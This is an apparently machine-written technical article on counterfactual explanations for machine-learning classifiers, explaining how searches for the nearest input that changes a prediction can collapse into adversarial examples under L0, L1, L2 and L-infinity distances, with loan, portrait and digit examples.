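# Metric exploitation in counterfactual generation

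## What a counterfactual generator is asked to produce

A counterfactual explanation is a version of a machine-learning model's input, changed so that the model gives a different, chosen prediction. Comparing it with the original input shows what the original prediction depended on. In the usual example, a bank's model refuses a loan to an applicant who earns £30,000 a year, and the bank tells her that she would have got the loan if she earned £45,000. She can dispute the refusal or act on it without knowing how the model works internally. *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) introduces the method with this example.

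The model here is a classifier, a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, usually by computing a score. The same request makes sense for classifiers of photographs. If a classifier labels a portrait "not smiling", the request is for the smallest change to the picture that would make the label "smiling". A helpful answer is the same face with the corners of the mouth raised. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example, in which an altered MRI scan can help a doctor see whether a tumour diagnosis rested on the shape, size or texture of a region.

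Noise too faint to see, spread over the whole portrait, may also change the label, but this is unhelpful because the face is no closer to smiling. The altered portrait is an adversarial example, an input changed so that a model misclassifies it, usually through a change that a person would not notice or would find irrelevant.

### The objective and the search

Wachter and colleagues turn the request into a minimisation problem. Write $x$ for the original input, $x'$ for the changed one, $f$ for the classifier's output and $y'$ for the output that the user wants. The counterfactual is the $x'$ that solves

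$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\;\; \lambda\,(f(x')-y')^2 + d(x,x')$$

The distance measure $d(x,x')$ calculates how far the changed input is from the original. The squared term is the loss on the prediction, which is zero when the classifier gives exactly the desired output $y'$ and grows with the gap between them. Lambda ($\lambda$) sets the weight of the loss relative to the distance. Maximising over lambda makes the penalty for any remaining gap unlimited, so only an input that attains $y'$ solves the problem exactly. In practice, Wachter and colleagues solve for $x'$ at one value of lambda, then raise lambda and solve again until the prediction is close enough.

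A toy version of the loan shows why lambda has to rise. Suppose the bank's score is income divided by £45,000, the target score is 1, and distance is the change in income in thousands of pounds. With lambda at 50, the best solution is to leave the applicant's income unchanged, because any raise increases the distance by more than it reduces the weighted loss. At 100, the best solution is an income of about £34,900, which the bank would still refuse. At 1,000 it is just under £44,000, and at 10,000 it is about £44,900.

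Later methods keep this shape. Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Training*, write the general form as a loss on the prediction plus lambda times a penalty, where the penalty may be the distance or something more elaborate. (Lambda has changed sides. A large value there favours closeness, while in the 2017 formula it favours the change of prediction, and anyone comparing settings between two methods needs to check which convention applies.)

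The search usually uses gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks by adjusting their internal weights. Here the weights stay fixed and the procedure adjusts the input. At each step the program computes the gradient, which lists how fast the objective would rise if each number in the input rose. The program then moves every number slightly in the direction that lowers the objective, and repeats. In a photograph, this means adjusting every pixel separately. The procedure can settle in a local minimum, where the objective is lower than at nearby points but not the lowest overall, so Wachter and colleagues start from several random inputs and keep the best result.

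### Measuring the change

The choice of $d$ determines which input counts as nearest. Four formulas for $d$ recur in this literature, and an example with three numbers is enough to show how they differ. Suppose the applicant's file lists her income in thousands of pounds, her years in her present job and her number of open loans, and that each of the following changes would turn the refusal into an approval.

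| Change (income, years, loans) | L0 | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +6, 0, 0 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| +4, 0, −3 | 2 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| +3, +3, −3 | 3 | 9 | 5.2 | 3 |

L0 counts the numbers that changed, though it is not strictly a norm. L1 adds up the sizes of the changes. L2 is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. L-infinity is the largest single change. For the same applicant and model, the nearest approval, and therefore the explanation, depends on which of these is used. It is a £6,000 raise alone under L0 and L1, the second row under L2, and the third row under L-infinity.

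The table also treats one open loan as equal to £1,000, which is arbitrary. Wachter and colleagues suggest starting with an L1 distance and refining it for each task. This distance divides each feature's change by the feature's median absolute deviation, a measure of how widely it varies across the data. They favour L1 because it tends to leave most features unchanged, and a short list of changes is easier to explain.

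Attacks on image classifiers tend to measure distance differently. The SLDS LMU lecture slides *Adversarial Examples and Counterfactual Explanations* pair L2 and L-infinity with adversarial examples, and L0 and L1 with counterfactuals. This is only a tendency, since Freiesleben's *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (2021) also lists attacks that use L0 and L1. The choice of measure can change which of two edits counts as smaller. In a 28 by 28 pixel image of a handwritten digit, with brightness from 0 to 1, shifting all 784 pixels by 0.1 gives an L2 distance of 2.8 and an L-infinity distance of 0.1. Erasing a stroke of 20 fully bright pixels gives about 4.5 and 1. By both measures, the brightness shift is the smaller change, although the missing stroke is the one that could turn one digit into another. L1 reverses the order, with a distance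 of 78.4 for the shift and 20 for the erased stroke.

### Validity, closeness and realism

Oueslati and colleagues list three properties that a visual counterfactual needs, and the same three apply to loans: validity, closeness and realism. A counterfactual is valid if the classifier gives it the desired prediction. Over a batch of generated inputs, validity, or the flip rate, is the share that receive that prediction. Closeness means that the measured distance between the original and generated inputs is small. Realism, which much of the literature calls plausibility, is how well the generated input could pass for a real case of the target class.

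For loans, Altmeyer and colleagues take realism to mean that an applicant who follows the advice should end up with a credit profile genuinely similar to those of people who repaid their loans. A profile can fail this test even when every entry is unremarkable on its own. *P$^2$CE* (2026) gives the example of a young person with high investments, a combination that is uncommon in real data and that a counterfactual should therefore not recommend.

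A classifier's input space contains every combination of numbers it will accept, but real data lie near a thin region of that space called the data manifold. For example, almost all possible 28-by-28 grids look like static, and only a tiny fraction look like digits. Freiesleben illustrates this with a lending model that takes in an applicant's salary and number of pets. A negative number of pets is meaningless, while five million pets is intelligible but will not occur. Twenty or so pets on €10,000 a year is unrealistic because the applicant could not afford to keep them. A salary of €29,000 with four pets can be realistic even if the training data contain no such applicant.

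To be realistic in the sense this literature needs, a counterfactual must lie near the data manifold, but it must also be a realistic example of the target class. For example, a flawless portrait of an unsmiling face is a realistic photograph but not a realistic example of "smiling", even if the classifier labels it that way.

The objective has a loss term for validity and a distance term for closeness, but no term for realism. This omission caused problems in Wachter and colleagues' first experiment. They trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade-point average and entrance-exam score, then searched for the nearest input with an average predicted grade, using plain squared L2 distance. The data code race as 0 or 1, but the search returned values such as 0.3, −0.4 and −1.0. When they forced race to be 0 or 1, the search returned unrealistic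 grade-point averages instead, including 8.4 for one student and −1.6 for another, although the students' real averages ran from 2.4 to 3.7. These were good solutions according to the objective. Rescaling the features brought the grades back into range, but someone first had to look at the output and recognise that no such student could exist.

Metric exploitation occurs when the search finds a counterfactual that satisfies the distance measure and the classifier but lacks the realism or meaning they were meant to ensure. This can happen because the search optimises proxies. The distance measure stands in for whether a person would consider the change small, and the classifier's output stands in for whether the changed input now belongs to the other class.

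Oueslati and colleagues observe that an adversarial image often meets the mathematical requirements for validity and proximity, and that a counterfactual search can "inadvertently collapse into an adversarial attack". Their example of such an attack is the Fast Gradient Sign Method, which shifts every pixel by the same small amount, up or down according to the sign of its gradient entry. A counterfactual search follows the same kind of gradient, but over many steps and with a distance penalty. Altmeyer and colleagues make use of this overlap by taking unfinished counterfactuals from partway through a search and training the classifier on them as adversarial examples.

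### How a counterfactual differs from an adversarial example

The same formula produces counterfactuals and adversarial examples, and researchers disagree about whether the two are the same thing. Wachter and colleagues come close to saying they are. They call an adversarial perturbation "a counterfactual by a different name", though they add that the standard attacks use unsuitable distance functions and that the resulting images seem to lie slightly outside the space of real ones. Freiesleben argues that the concepts differ, using an imaginary classifier that is always right. Given a picture of a 3, one can still search for the nearest picture that this classifier labels 9, and the result will be a counterfactual, a 9 that resembles the 3. But no adversarial example exists for this classifier, because nothing fools it. With other classifiers, a particular input can still be both.

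His definitions locate the difference in two places. A counterfactual to $x$ is an input $c$ for which

$$d(c,x)\ \text{is minimal subject to}\ f(c)\neq f(x)$$

An adversarial is an input $a$ for which

$$d(a,x)<\epsilon,\qquad f(a)\neq f(x),\qquad f(a)\neq y_{a,\text{true}}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the largest distance the attacker can tolerate, and $y_{a,\text{true}}$ is the correct label of the altered input, which a human expert often supplies. An adversarial example must therefore be misclassified and lie within $\epsilon$ of the original input. A counterfactual can be classified correctly or incorrectly, but it must be as close to the original as possible.

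One difference between counterfactuals and adversarial examples concerns the true label, because an adversarial example must be misclassified. In Freiesleben's loan example, an applicant learns that she would have been approved with €5,000 more in salary and one fewer outstanding loan. If people with that improved profile do repay, the approval is correct, and the changed file is a counterfactual but not adversarial. Now suppose the model has learned an association between pets and repayment from past lending data, and it approves the applicant after she claims two pets she does not own. Freiesleben offers this as an adversarial example, while the SLDS LMU slides present the statement that two more pets would have secured the loan as an example of both kinds at once. Whether the file meets the strict definition of adversarial depends on whether she would have repaid, which the invented pets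 do not affect. If the original refusal was right, the approval is a misclassification and the file is adversarial. If she would have repaid, the refusal was the error, and the model has now reached the correct answer for a bad reason. The file is then not adversarial under the strict definition, but it is no better as an explanation of creditworthiness.

Freiesleben gives a clearer example with images, showing a six and a five that differ mainly in the lower-left stroke. The classifier labels both correctly, so the pair is an acceptable counterfactual and shows which stroke the classifier relies on. He compares this pair with a zero surrounded by scattered dots, which the classifier labels as a five even though anyone can see that it is still a zero.

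Tolerating extra distance can make a counterfactual misleading as an explanation. A model might approve two altered versions of a loan file, one that is the closest possible and another that is identical except that it also changes the applicant's gender from female to male, which has no effect on the model's output. An applicant who receives the second file will conclude that her gender counted against her. Freiesleben argues that without minimal distance, a counterfactual shows a change that is sufficient but no longer necessary, so irrelevant changes can look like causes. This isn't a problem for an applicant trying to deceive the model, because if inventing either two or three pets would secure the loan, she can use either.

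The same asymmetry appears with digits. Stray marks at the top of the altered six would wrongly suggest that the top of the figure mattered. A few unnecessary dots around the misread zero would not stop the attack from working, and may improve it, since adversarials farther from the decision boundary (where the predicted class changes) tend to transfer better between models. Freiesleben treats this second distinction as the minor one, because an input that is near but not nearest may still explain something, whereas a correctly classified input is not an attack. Altmeyer and colleagues mention only the first distinction when they summarise him as showing that adversarial examples are the counterfactuals that achieve misclassification. His own wording also allows for adversarials that are farther from the original input.

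Freiesleben's definition of adversarial examples covers only inputs that have a true label. Some inputs, such as the law student whose race is −0.4, have none because they are too unrealistic for an expert to classify. Metric exploitation is therefore a wider category than adversarial examples, and a check for misclassification alone will miss part of it. The true label also appears nowhere in the objective. Freiesleben concedes that such labels are expensive to obtain or unknown, and that in the image domain misclassification happens more or less by accident. The altered six and the dotted zero both have the desired prediction and a small distance, so a generator that minimises the 2017 formula cannot distinguish them and stops searching when it finds either.

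## Why the nearest input that changes a prediction is often adversarial

On images, a search for the smallest change tends to reach something like the dotted zero before anything like the altered six. Training shapes a classifier's response only to the kinds of variation in its data. Most possible changes to an image lie outside that variation, and the classifier responds to those too, more or less by accident. The search uses whichever directions move the prediction most per unit of distance, so it picks up the accidental responses along with the learned ones. When there are enough accidental responses, they account for most of the change.

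### Directions that training leaves free

Suppose the corner pixels are black in every image of a set of handwritten digits. A classifier can then give a corner pixel any weight without affecting its training loss, because the weight always multiplies zero. The weight keeps its initial value, usually a small random number. A counterfactual search can still brighten the corner, and the resulting change in the score depends on that leftover weight. *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images* (2016) proposes the general hypothesis that the training objective is "essentially agnostic" to a network's behaviour outside the region where the data lie. More data of the same kind would not help, since the new digits would have black corners too.

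*Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) proves a version of this for a neural network with one layer of hidden units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the inputs and passes it on if it is positive, and the score is a fixed combination of the results. The proof assumes that the data lie in a linear subspace, which leaves $\ell$ of the $d$ input directions unused. Each step of gradient descent changes a unit's weights by adding multiples of the training inputs. These inputs have no component in the unused directions, so the weights there keep their random starting values.

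Those values still count once an input leaves the subspace. If $k$ of the $m$ hidden units are active at a real input, the part of the gradient that points out of the data has length at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{k\,\ell}{2\,m\,d}}$$

with probability at least $1-e^{-\ell/16}$ over the random start. With half the units active, this is about 0.47 when 90% of the directions are unused and about 0.16 when 10% are.

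A large gradient makes it plausible but not certain that a small change can flip the prediction, so Melamed and colleagues also prove that such a change exists. The same direction works for every input in the subspace, and only the length varies. The result is an odd counterfactual, because a step at right angles to the data increases the distance to every real example of both classes, including the class it is supposed to illustrate.

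This second theorem requires at least $32(m-1)\log(m^2d)$ unused directions. With 784 inputs, as in a 28 by 28 image, no network with more than three hidden units qualifies. Melamed and colleagues call a requirement of this kind a limitation of their proof technique, and their experiments go beyond the theorem. They reduced the images in MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, to 32 directions of variation, trained a three-layer network on them, and then attacked 200 points. Starting the first layer from smaller random weights made the network harder to fool with changes outside those directions, but barely affected how easily changes within them fooled it. We would expect this pattern if leftover starting weights are responsible for the vulnerability.

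Real images lie only roughly on a flat, lower-dimensional surface. In MNIST, 86 of the 784 directions account for 90% of the variance, and 153 account for 95%. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs with 3,072 numbers each, the counts are 98 and 216. The images still vary a little in the remaining directions, so training weakly influences the weights there.

### A linear example with 10,000 pixels

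The effect of distance is easiest to see in a linear classifier, whose score is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant. For example, the input might be a portrait of 100 by 100 pixels, each with a brightness from 0 to 1. Every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, in no pattern that a person would recognise, and the score must rise by 1 for the label to become "smiling". Changing a pixel's brightness in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by 0.01 times the size of the change.

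Three edits each achieve the required rise in the score, assuming the pixels have room to move. Edit (a) shifts all 10,000 pixels by 0.01, each in the direction that raises the score. Edit (b) shifts 100 scattered pixels by the full range of 1. Edit (c) redraws the mouth, changing 400 pixels by 0.5. These pixels have to follow the shape of a smile, so they cannot all change in the direction that raises the score, and 300 raise it while 100 lower it. The net effect is that of 200 pixels raising the score, which gives 200 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 1.

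| Edit | L0 | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) faint change everywhere | 10,000 | 100 | 1 | 0.01 |
| (b) scattered dots | 100 | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| (c) redrawn mouth | 400 | 200 | 10 | 0.5 |

Under L2, the faint change is ten times closer to the original than the smile is, and the dots are as far away as the smile. Under L1, both unrealistic edits are closer than the smile. Under L0, the dots are closest and the faint change is by far the farthest. A practitioner who changes the distance measure to get rid of one artefact may get the other instead.

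The unrealistic edits also have the smallest possible L1 distance and change the fewest possible pixels. Changing a pixel's brightness by one unit can add at most 0.01 to the score, so raising the score by 1 requires an L1 distance of at least 100. Each pixel can change by at most 1, so the edit must also change at least 100 pixels. Any realistic edit that includes unhelpful pixels must have an L1 distance greater than 100.

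Random changes of the same size have almost no effect on the score. If each pixel moves up or down by 0.01 at random, the effects mostly cancel, and the score typically shifts by about 0.01, a hundredth of what is needed to change the prediction. The classifier can therefore be accurate on grainy photographs and still have an adversarial example at an L2 distance of 1.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, give the general form of the argument. If $n$ inputs have weights of average size $m$, and each moves by $\epsilon$ in the direction that helps change the prediction, the score changes by $\epsilon m n$. The effect on the score therefore grows with $n$, even though no input moves by more than $\epsilon$. They tested this on logistic regression, a linear classifier, trained to tell 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% on ordinary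 digits to 99% when each pixel was moved by 0.25.

### The smallest change for a linear model

For L2 distance the smallest change has an exact formula. Let the score be $f(x)=w^\top x+b$ and let $m$ now stand for the margin, the amount by which the score has to change. A change $\delta$ must satisfy $w^\top\delta=m$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the size of a product $w^\top\delta$ is never more than the product of the two lengths, so

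$$|m|\le\|w\|_2\,\|\delta\|_2,\qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad \|\delta\|_2\ge\frac{|m|}{\|w\|_2}.$$

The two sides are equal only when $\delta$ points along $w$, which gives

$$\delta^*=\frac{m}{\|w\|_2^2}\,w.$$

The smallest distance is thus the margin divided by the length of the weight vector. In the portrait example, the weight vector has length $\sqrt{10{,}000\times0.01^2}=1$ and the margin is 1, so the smallest distance is 1. Edit (a) achieves this by moving every pixel by 0.01.

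The formula has no term for the data, so the solution copies the weights, including any that training never shaped. Suppose that real portraits vary in only 100 of the 10,000 independent directions and that the weight vector has an equal component in each direction. Then 99% of the squared length of $\delta^*$ lies outside the data. The part of the weight vector inside the data has length 0.1, so the smallest change that stays there has length 1/0.1 = 10. Since the goal is to minimize length, a generator that returned this change would do ten times worse than one that returned $\delta^*$.

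### Why more optimisation can make the result worse

Suppose a search has found the redrawn mouth, at a distance of 10. That edit is the sum of two perpendicular parts. One lies along the weights, has length 1 and produces the whole change in score. The other has length $\sqrt{99}$, or about 9.95, and doesn't affect the score, but it concentrates the change on the mouth and gives it the shape of a smile.

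The optimiser can shorten the edit by shrinking the second part without changing the prediction. If a share $u$ of that part remains, the distance is $\sqrt{1+99u^2}$, which falls from 10 to 5.1 when half is left and to 1.4 when a tenth is left. Validity stays perfect and closeness improves at every step, while the smile fades into a faint pattern over the whole picture.

In practice, generators rarely find the nearest input that changes the prediction. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) distinguishes a strong counterfactual, which solves the nearest-point problem exactly, from the weaker kind that working algorithms return, where a closer input might also change the prediction. A crude search may therefore stop at a recognisable edit that a better search would have discarded. More steps, more random starts or a stronger optimiser bring the result closer to the exact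 solution. Altmeyer and colleagues define an adversarial example by how small the change is instead of by misclassification, and under that definition too, a counterfactual becomes adversarial once the change is small enough.

The optimiser's result is reasonable, because the part it removed had no effect on the output and was therefore the kind of irrelevant change that Freiesleben wants minimal distance to exclude. Edit (a) is an accurate account of this classifier, which does respond to a faint pattern spread over the whole image, whereas edit (c) overstates the importance of the mouth. But a person looking at edit (a) cannot read the pattern, and may wrongly conclude that the explanation has failed, when in fact the classifier relies on something other than smiles.

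When a classifier does rely on the right features, longer optimisation helps, because the part it removes is then real clutter.

### Why the number of pixels is not enough

High dimension is one explanation for the result, though probably not the only one. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) illustrates this with points on a sphere that a flat boundary divides in half. In three dimensions, the average distance from a point to the boundary is half the radius. In 10,000 dimensions it is less than 1% of the radius, so almost every point is close to the boundary between classes.

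Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, object that dimension does not have this effect on every problem, because extra pixels increase the score as well as the change in score, so their ratio stays constant. To test this, they enlarged the 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200, about fifty times as many pixels, and trained a linear classifier at each size. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. The L2 change that fooled them on 99% of the test digits grew from 4.6 to 31, roughly in proportion to image width, and was no less visible in the larger images.

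They also built a problem with no adversarial examples. Each image is 100 by 100 pixels, as in the portrait example. The left half is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. After training on 5,000 images of each class, the linear classifier had weights near zero on the left and roughly equal weights on the right. The smallest change that alters its prediction turns the right half from black to grey, and a larger one turns it white. Even with 10,000 pixels and plain L2 distance, the optimiser finds the change a person would have chosen.

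The portrait classifier differs because its weights point mostly in directions unrelated to real differences between the classes. Tanay and Griffin measure this by the angle between a classifier's weights and the line joining the average images of the two classes. In their toy problem the angle is zero. For edit (c), the angle between the weights and the realistic change is about 84 degrees, so the realistic change has little effect for its length.

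A classifier's boundary can tilt a long way with almost no loss of accuracy. Tanay and Griffin imagine tilting a flat boundary towards a direction in which the data hardly vary. If the variance in that direction is a millionth of the variance across the boundary, a tilt from 9 degrees to 81 degrees changes the label of only 0.2% of the data. By their formula for data with no variance at all in that direction, the same tilt would bring every point about six times closer to the boundary. Accuracy on a test set would barely change, but a counterfactual search would find the closer boundary immediately. They found that weak regularisation (a weak penalty on large weights during training) led to large tilts. Some tilt can improve accuracy, however, because the most accurate boundary need not lie squarely between the two class averages.

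Their objection limits what we can conclude from the experiment on 3s and 7s. The pattern that fooled Goodfellow and colleagues' classifier was plainly visible, and Tanay and Griffin argue that it looks like an average 3 minus an average 7. A linear classifier trained on digits is therefore a milder case than the portrait example, whose patternless weights are closer to the faint noise that fools deep networks on photographs.

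### What carries over to deep networks

A deep network has no single weight vector, but its gradient at a particular input can be used in the same way. The gradient gives the direction in which the score rises fastest per unit of L2 distance, and the margin divided by the gradient's length gives a first estimate of the distance to the boundary. *DeepFool* (2015) introduced an attack based on this idea. For a linear classifier with several classes, the attack finds the nearest of the flat boundaries around the input and projects the input onto it. For a deep network, according to the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017), the attack treats the network as linear at the current point, takes the step given by the linear formula, then recomputes the gradient and repeats.

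The linear approximation is accurate enough to produce adversarial inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues made a neural network misclassify 89.4% of MNIST test digits by moving each pixel by 0.25 in a single step along the signs of the gradient. On CIFAR-10, moves of 0.1 produced an error rate of 87.15%. The networks' average confidence in their wrong answers was above 96% in both cases, so accepting only confident predictions would not have filtered these images out.

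The portrait calculation is an approximation. Many networks are built from linear pieces, and the calculation would be exact if an image and its adversarial version lay on the same piece. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that they do not, and that a network is noticeably less linear along the attack direction than along a random one. Because the slope changes along the way, the estimated distance can be wrong for a deep network. The free directions do not depend on this approximation, since Melamed and colleagues' proof concerns a non-linear network. Nobody has extended that proof to curved data manifolds in general, which they list as an open problem.

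### Where counterfactual methods and attacks coincide

The linear formula also makes it possible to compare counterfactual generators with attacks directly. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, did this for the method of Wachter and colleagues and two attacks, DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack. The Carlini–Wagner attack minimises the distance plus $c$ times a loss that reaches zero when the prediction changes. For a linear score and L2 distance, the three methods make these changes to the input:

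$$\delta_{\text{Wachter}}=\frac{s-f(x)}{\lambda+\|w\|_2^2}\,w,\qquad \delta_{\text{C\&W}}=c\,w,\qquad \delta_{\text{DeepFool}}=-\frac{f(x)}{\|w\|_2^2}\,w.$$

Here $s$ is the target score, and $\lambda$ multiplies the distance instead of the loss. The paper describes raising $\lambda$ until the score reaches its target, but in this formula $\lambda$ has to fall. All three changes point along $w$ and differ only in length. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, Wachter's method matches DeepFool if the target score is 0 (a predicted probability of one half), and it matches the Carlini–Wagner attack if $c=(s-f(x))/\|w\|_2^2$. Adjusting $\lambda$ cannot turn the adversarial solution into a meaningful one, because it only changes how far the input moves along the same line.

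For other settings, Pawelczyk and colleagues prove an upper limit on how far apart the solutions can be. For Wachter's method and the Carlini–Wagner attack it is

$$\|x_{\text{Wachter}}-x_{\text{C\&W}}\|_p\le\left\|\frac{1}{\lambda}\left(I-\frac{ww^\top}{\lambda+\|w\|_2^2}\right)(s-f(x))-cI\right\|_p\|w\|_p,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The limit for DeepFool has the same form, with $-f(x)/\|w\|_2^2$ in place of $c$. Pawelczyk and colleagues read the bounds as showing that the methods agree more closely for inputs near the decision boundary, where $f(x)$ is already close to $s$.

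The bounds hold but can be very loose. For a model with two or more inputs, a weight vector of length 1, a margin of 1, $c=1$ and $\lambda=0.01$, the exact formulas put the two L2 solutions about 0.01 apart, while the bound allows a distance of 99. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, the solutions merge but the bound grows without limit, so the equivalence follows from the exact formulas and not from the bound.

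They also compare C-CHVAE, a counterfactual method, with the natural adversarial example attack (NAE). Both search the codes of a generator, a model that turns short codes into realistic data. If both use the same generator and the same way of finding an input's code, and every feature may change, they have the same objective. In general, their results differ by at most $L(r_C+r_N)$, where $L$ is the largest factor by which the generator can magnify the distance between two codes, and $r_C$ and $r_N$ are the distances in code space at which the two searches succeed. Keeping a search close to realistic data therefore does not by itself distinguish explanations from attacks.

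Pawelczyk and colleagues trained a logistic regression and a small neural network on each of three tables of personal data: Adult (48,842 people, to predict whether income exceeds $50,000), COMPAS (10,000 defendants, to predict a bail outcome), and German Credit (1,000 credit applications). They then ranked the features by how each method had changed them and computed the rank correlation between methods, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The averages are below, with logistic regression before the slash and the neural network after it.

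| Counterfactual method and attack | COMPAS | Adult | German Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter and Carlini–Wagner | 0.88 / 0.93 | 0.95 / 0.92 | 0.92 / 0.98 |
| Wachter and DeepFool | 0.91 / 0.97 | 0.92 / 0.93 | 0.92 / 0.97 |
| Wachter and NAE | 0.57 / 0.71 | 0.83 / 0.74 | 0.44 / 0.71 |
| C-CHVAE and Carlini–Wagner | 0.67 / 0.67 | 0.86 / 0.70 | 0.52 / 0.72 |
| C-CHVAE and DeepFool | 0.68 / 0.65 | 0.80 / 0.63 | 0.57 / 0.72 |
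| C-CHVAE and NAE | 0.94 / 1.00 | 0.90 / 0.98 | 0.99 / 0.99 |

How a method searches affects its solutions much more than whether it is meant to explain a model or attack it. Wachter's method agrees more with the gradient attacks than with the attack that uses a generator, while C-CHVAE agrees more with the generator attack. Rank correlation ignores the size of a change, so Pawelczyk and colleagues also measured the L2 gaps between solutions, which they present only as plots. No gap exceeded its theoretical bound. The bounds were closest to the measured gaps on German Credit and looser on Adult, where the models had larger gradients. With logistic regression, Wachter's solutions also matched those of the gradient attacks under strict thresholds for what counts as a match.

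These results show that the two kinds of method return similar inputs, but not that those inputs are adversarial. Nobody checked whether the altered applicants would have repaid or earned more, so the experiments don't show how many were misclassified. Pawelczyk and colleagues also did not vary how much they optimised, so the claim that more optimisation can make results worse rests on the geometric argument above.

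### Tables with few columns

The problem is usually milder in tables with few columns, as we would expect if free directions and large numbers of inputs cause it. If the weight vector again has length 1, with weights of equal size, and the score must change by 1, the smallest L2 distance is 1 for any number of inputs, but each input changes by only $1/\sqrt{n}$. This change is 0.01 with 10,000 pixels, 0.2 with 25 columns and 0.5 with four. If every column runs from 0 to 1, a change of half the range in each of four columns is easy to see, and a person can judge whether it makes sense.

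Small tables also have fewer unused directions. For a table with 20 columns and two unused directions, Melamed and colleagues' first theorem guarantees an off-data gradient of only about 0.16 when half the units are active, and it guarantees this with a probability of just 12%.

Pawelczyk and colleagues' simplest experiment shows that the overlap with attacks can be harmless. They drew 5,000 points from two round clusters in the plane, centred on (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and trained a logistic regression to separate them. Wachter's method and DeepFool, an attack algorithm, returned exactly the same points. These points are good counterfactuals because the natural boundary between the clusters runs halfway between them, at right angles to the line joining their centres, so the smallest change that crosses it moves a point directly toward the other cluster.

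Even a model with few input columns can have adversarial examples close to its data. Melamed and colleagues trained a network on seven points along a line in a two-dimensional space, and a fairly small step off the line was enough to change the prediction. The training data left one of the two directions unconstrained. Tables contain similar gaps. A category such as marital status is often stored with one column per option, with a 1 in the column that applies and 0 in the rest. Two of these columns are never both 1 in the data, so training does not settle how the score should respond if they are. A simple rule that exactly one column must be 1 removes this freedom, but no such rule exists for the pixels of a face.

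Wachter and colleagues described each law student with only three features, and their search still returned impossible races and grades. Those errors were easy to spot, but unlikely combinations of ordinary values, such as a young person with high investments, are harder to see and can occur in any table where the data are sparse. *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior* (2026) therefore treats distance to the decision boundary and local support as separate quantities. It measures support by the distance from an input to its $k$th nearest neighbour in the target class, with a larger distance meaning weaker support. An applicant can be very close to the boundary and still far from anyone the bank has approved, and a search that minimises distance alone ignores this weak support.

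## Choosing a distance measure and how each one is exploited

Each distance measure assigns small distances to some changes, and a search that minimises distance will use those changes whether or not they are meaningful. Choosing a measure therefore means choosing which meaningless changes to penalise.

### L2 distance

L2 is the straight-line distance,

$$d(x,x')=\sqrt{\sum_k (x_k-x'_k)^2}.$$

L2 distance squares each feature's change, so it penalises one large change more heavily than several small ones with the same total. It suits someone who wants no single feature to move far. Squared L2 distance also has a smooth gradient, which helps the search.

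The formula leaves out the units of the features. Among the five law students whose results Wachter and colleagues print, exam scores ran from 18.3 to 48 and grade-point averages from 2.4 to 3.7, yet plain L2 charges the same for one point of either. When they divided each squared change by the feature's standard deviation, the grades stayed between 2.6 and 3.5. The search still returned values such as 0.2, 0.4 and −0.4 for race, because rescaling does not rule out impossible values. (Full rescaling would divide by the variance, the square of the standard deviation. With the formula they print, recording a feature in different units can still change which counterfactual is nearest.)

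In images, L2 compares each pixel only with the pixel in the same position. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018) point out in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* that blurring a picture changes it a great deal to the eye but only a little in L2. Kettunen, Härkönen and Lehtinen (2019) give the opposite example in *E-LPIPS* of shifting a picture by one pixel, which leaves it looking the same but can produce a large jump in L2. A counterfactual that moves the corners of a mouth by a few pixels may therefore be far from the original in L2, while the faint pattern in the 10,000-pixel example is very close.

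L2 also doesn't depend on where the data lie. Williams, Katakkar and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Distance Metrics for Counterfactual Explainability*, show this for a linear regression with normally distributed data. Minimising the prediction loss plus a squared L2 penalty is then equivalent to finding the most probable counterfactual, assuming that counterfactuals form a round cloud centred on the original input before the desired prediction is taken into account. This cloud is the same however the data are distributed. With ordinary settings, the resulting distribution of counterfactuals can lie entirely where real inputs almost never occur.

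### L1 divided by each feature's median absolute deviation

The measure that Wachter and colleagues suggest as a starting point is

$$d(x,x')=\sum_k\frac{|x_k-x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k},\qquad \mathrm{MAD}_k=\operatorname{median}_j\left(\left|X_{j,k}-\operatorname{median}_l(X_{l,k})\right|\right),$$

where $X_{j,k}$ is the value of feature $k$ for person $j$ in the data. The division removes the units and makes a change cheaper in a feature that varies widely. Medians also limit the influence of a few extreme values. On the law students, this measure left every grade-point average unchanged and altered only exam scores and race. Race still took values of 0.1 or 0.2 for four of the five students, until Wachter and colleagues forced it to be 0 or 1.

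A small loan table shows what the measure leaves out. Each row lists the same seven past applicants in the same order.

| Feature | Past applicants | Median | MAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income (£000) | 22, 28, 30, 34, 38, 40, 46 | 34 | 6 |
| Savings (£000) | 4, 2, 5, 7, 9, 12, 10 | 7 | 3 |
| Past default (1 = yes) | 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

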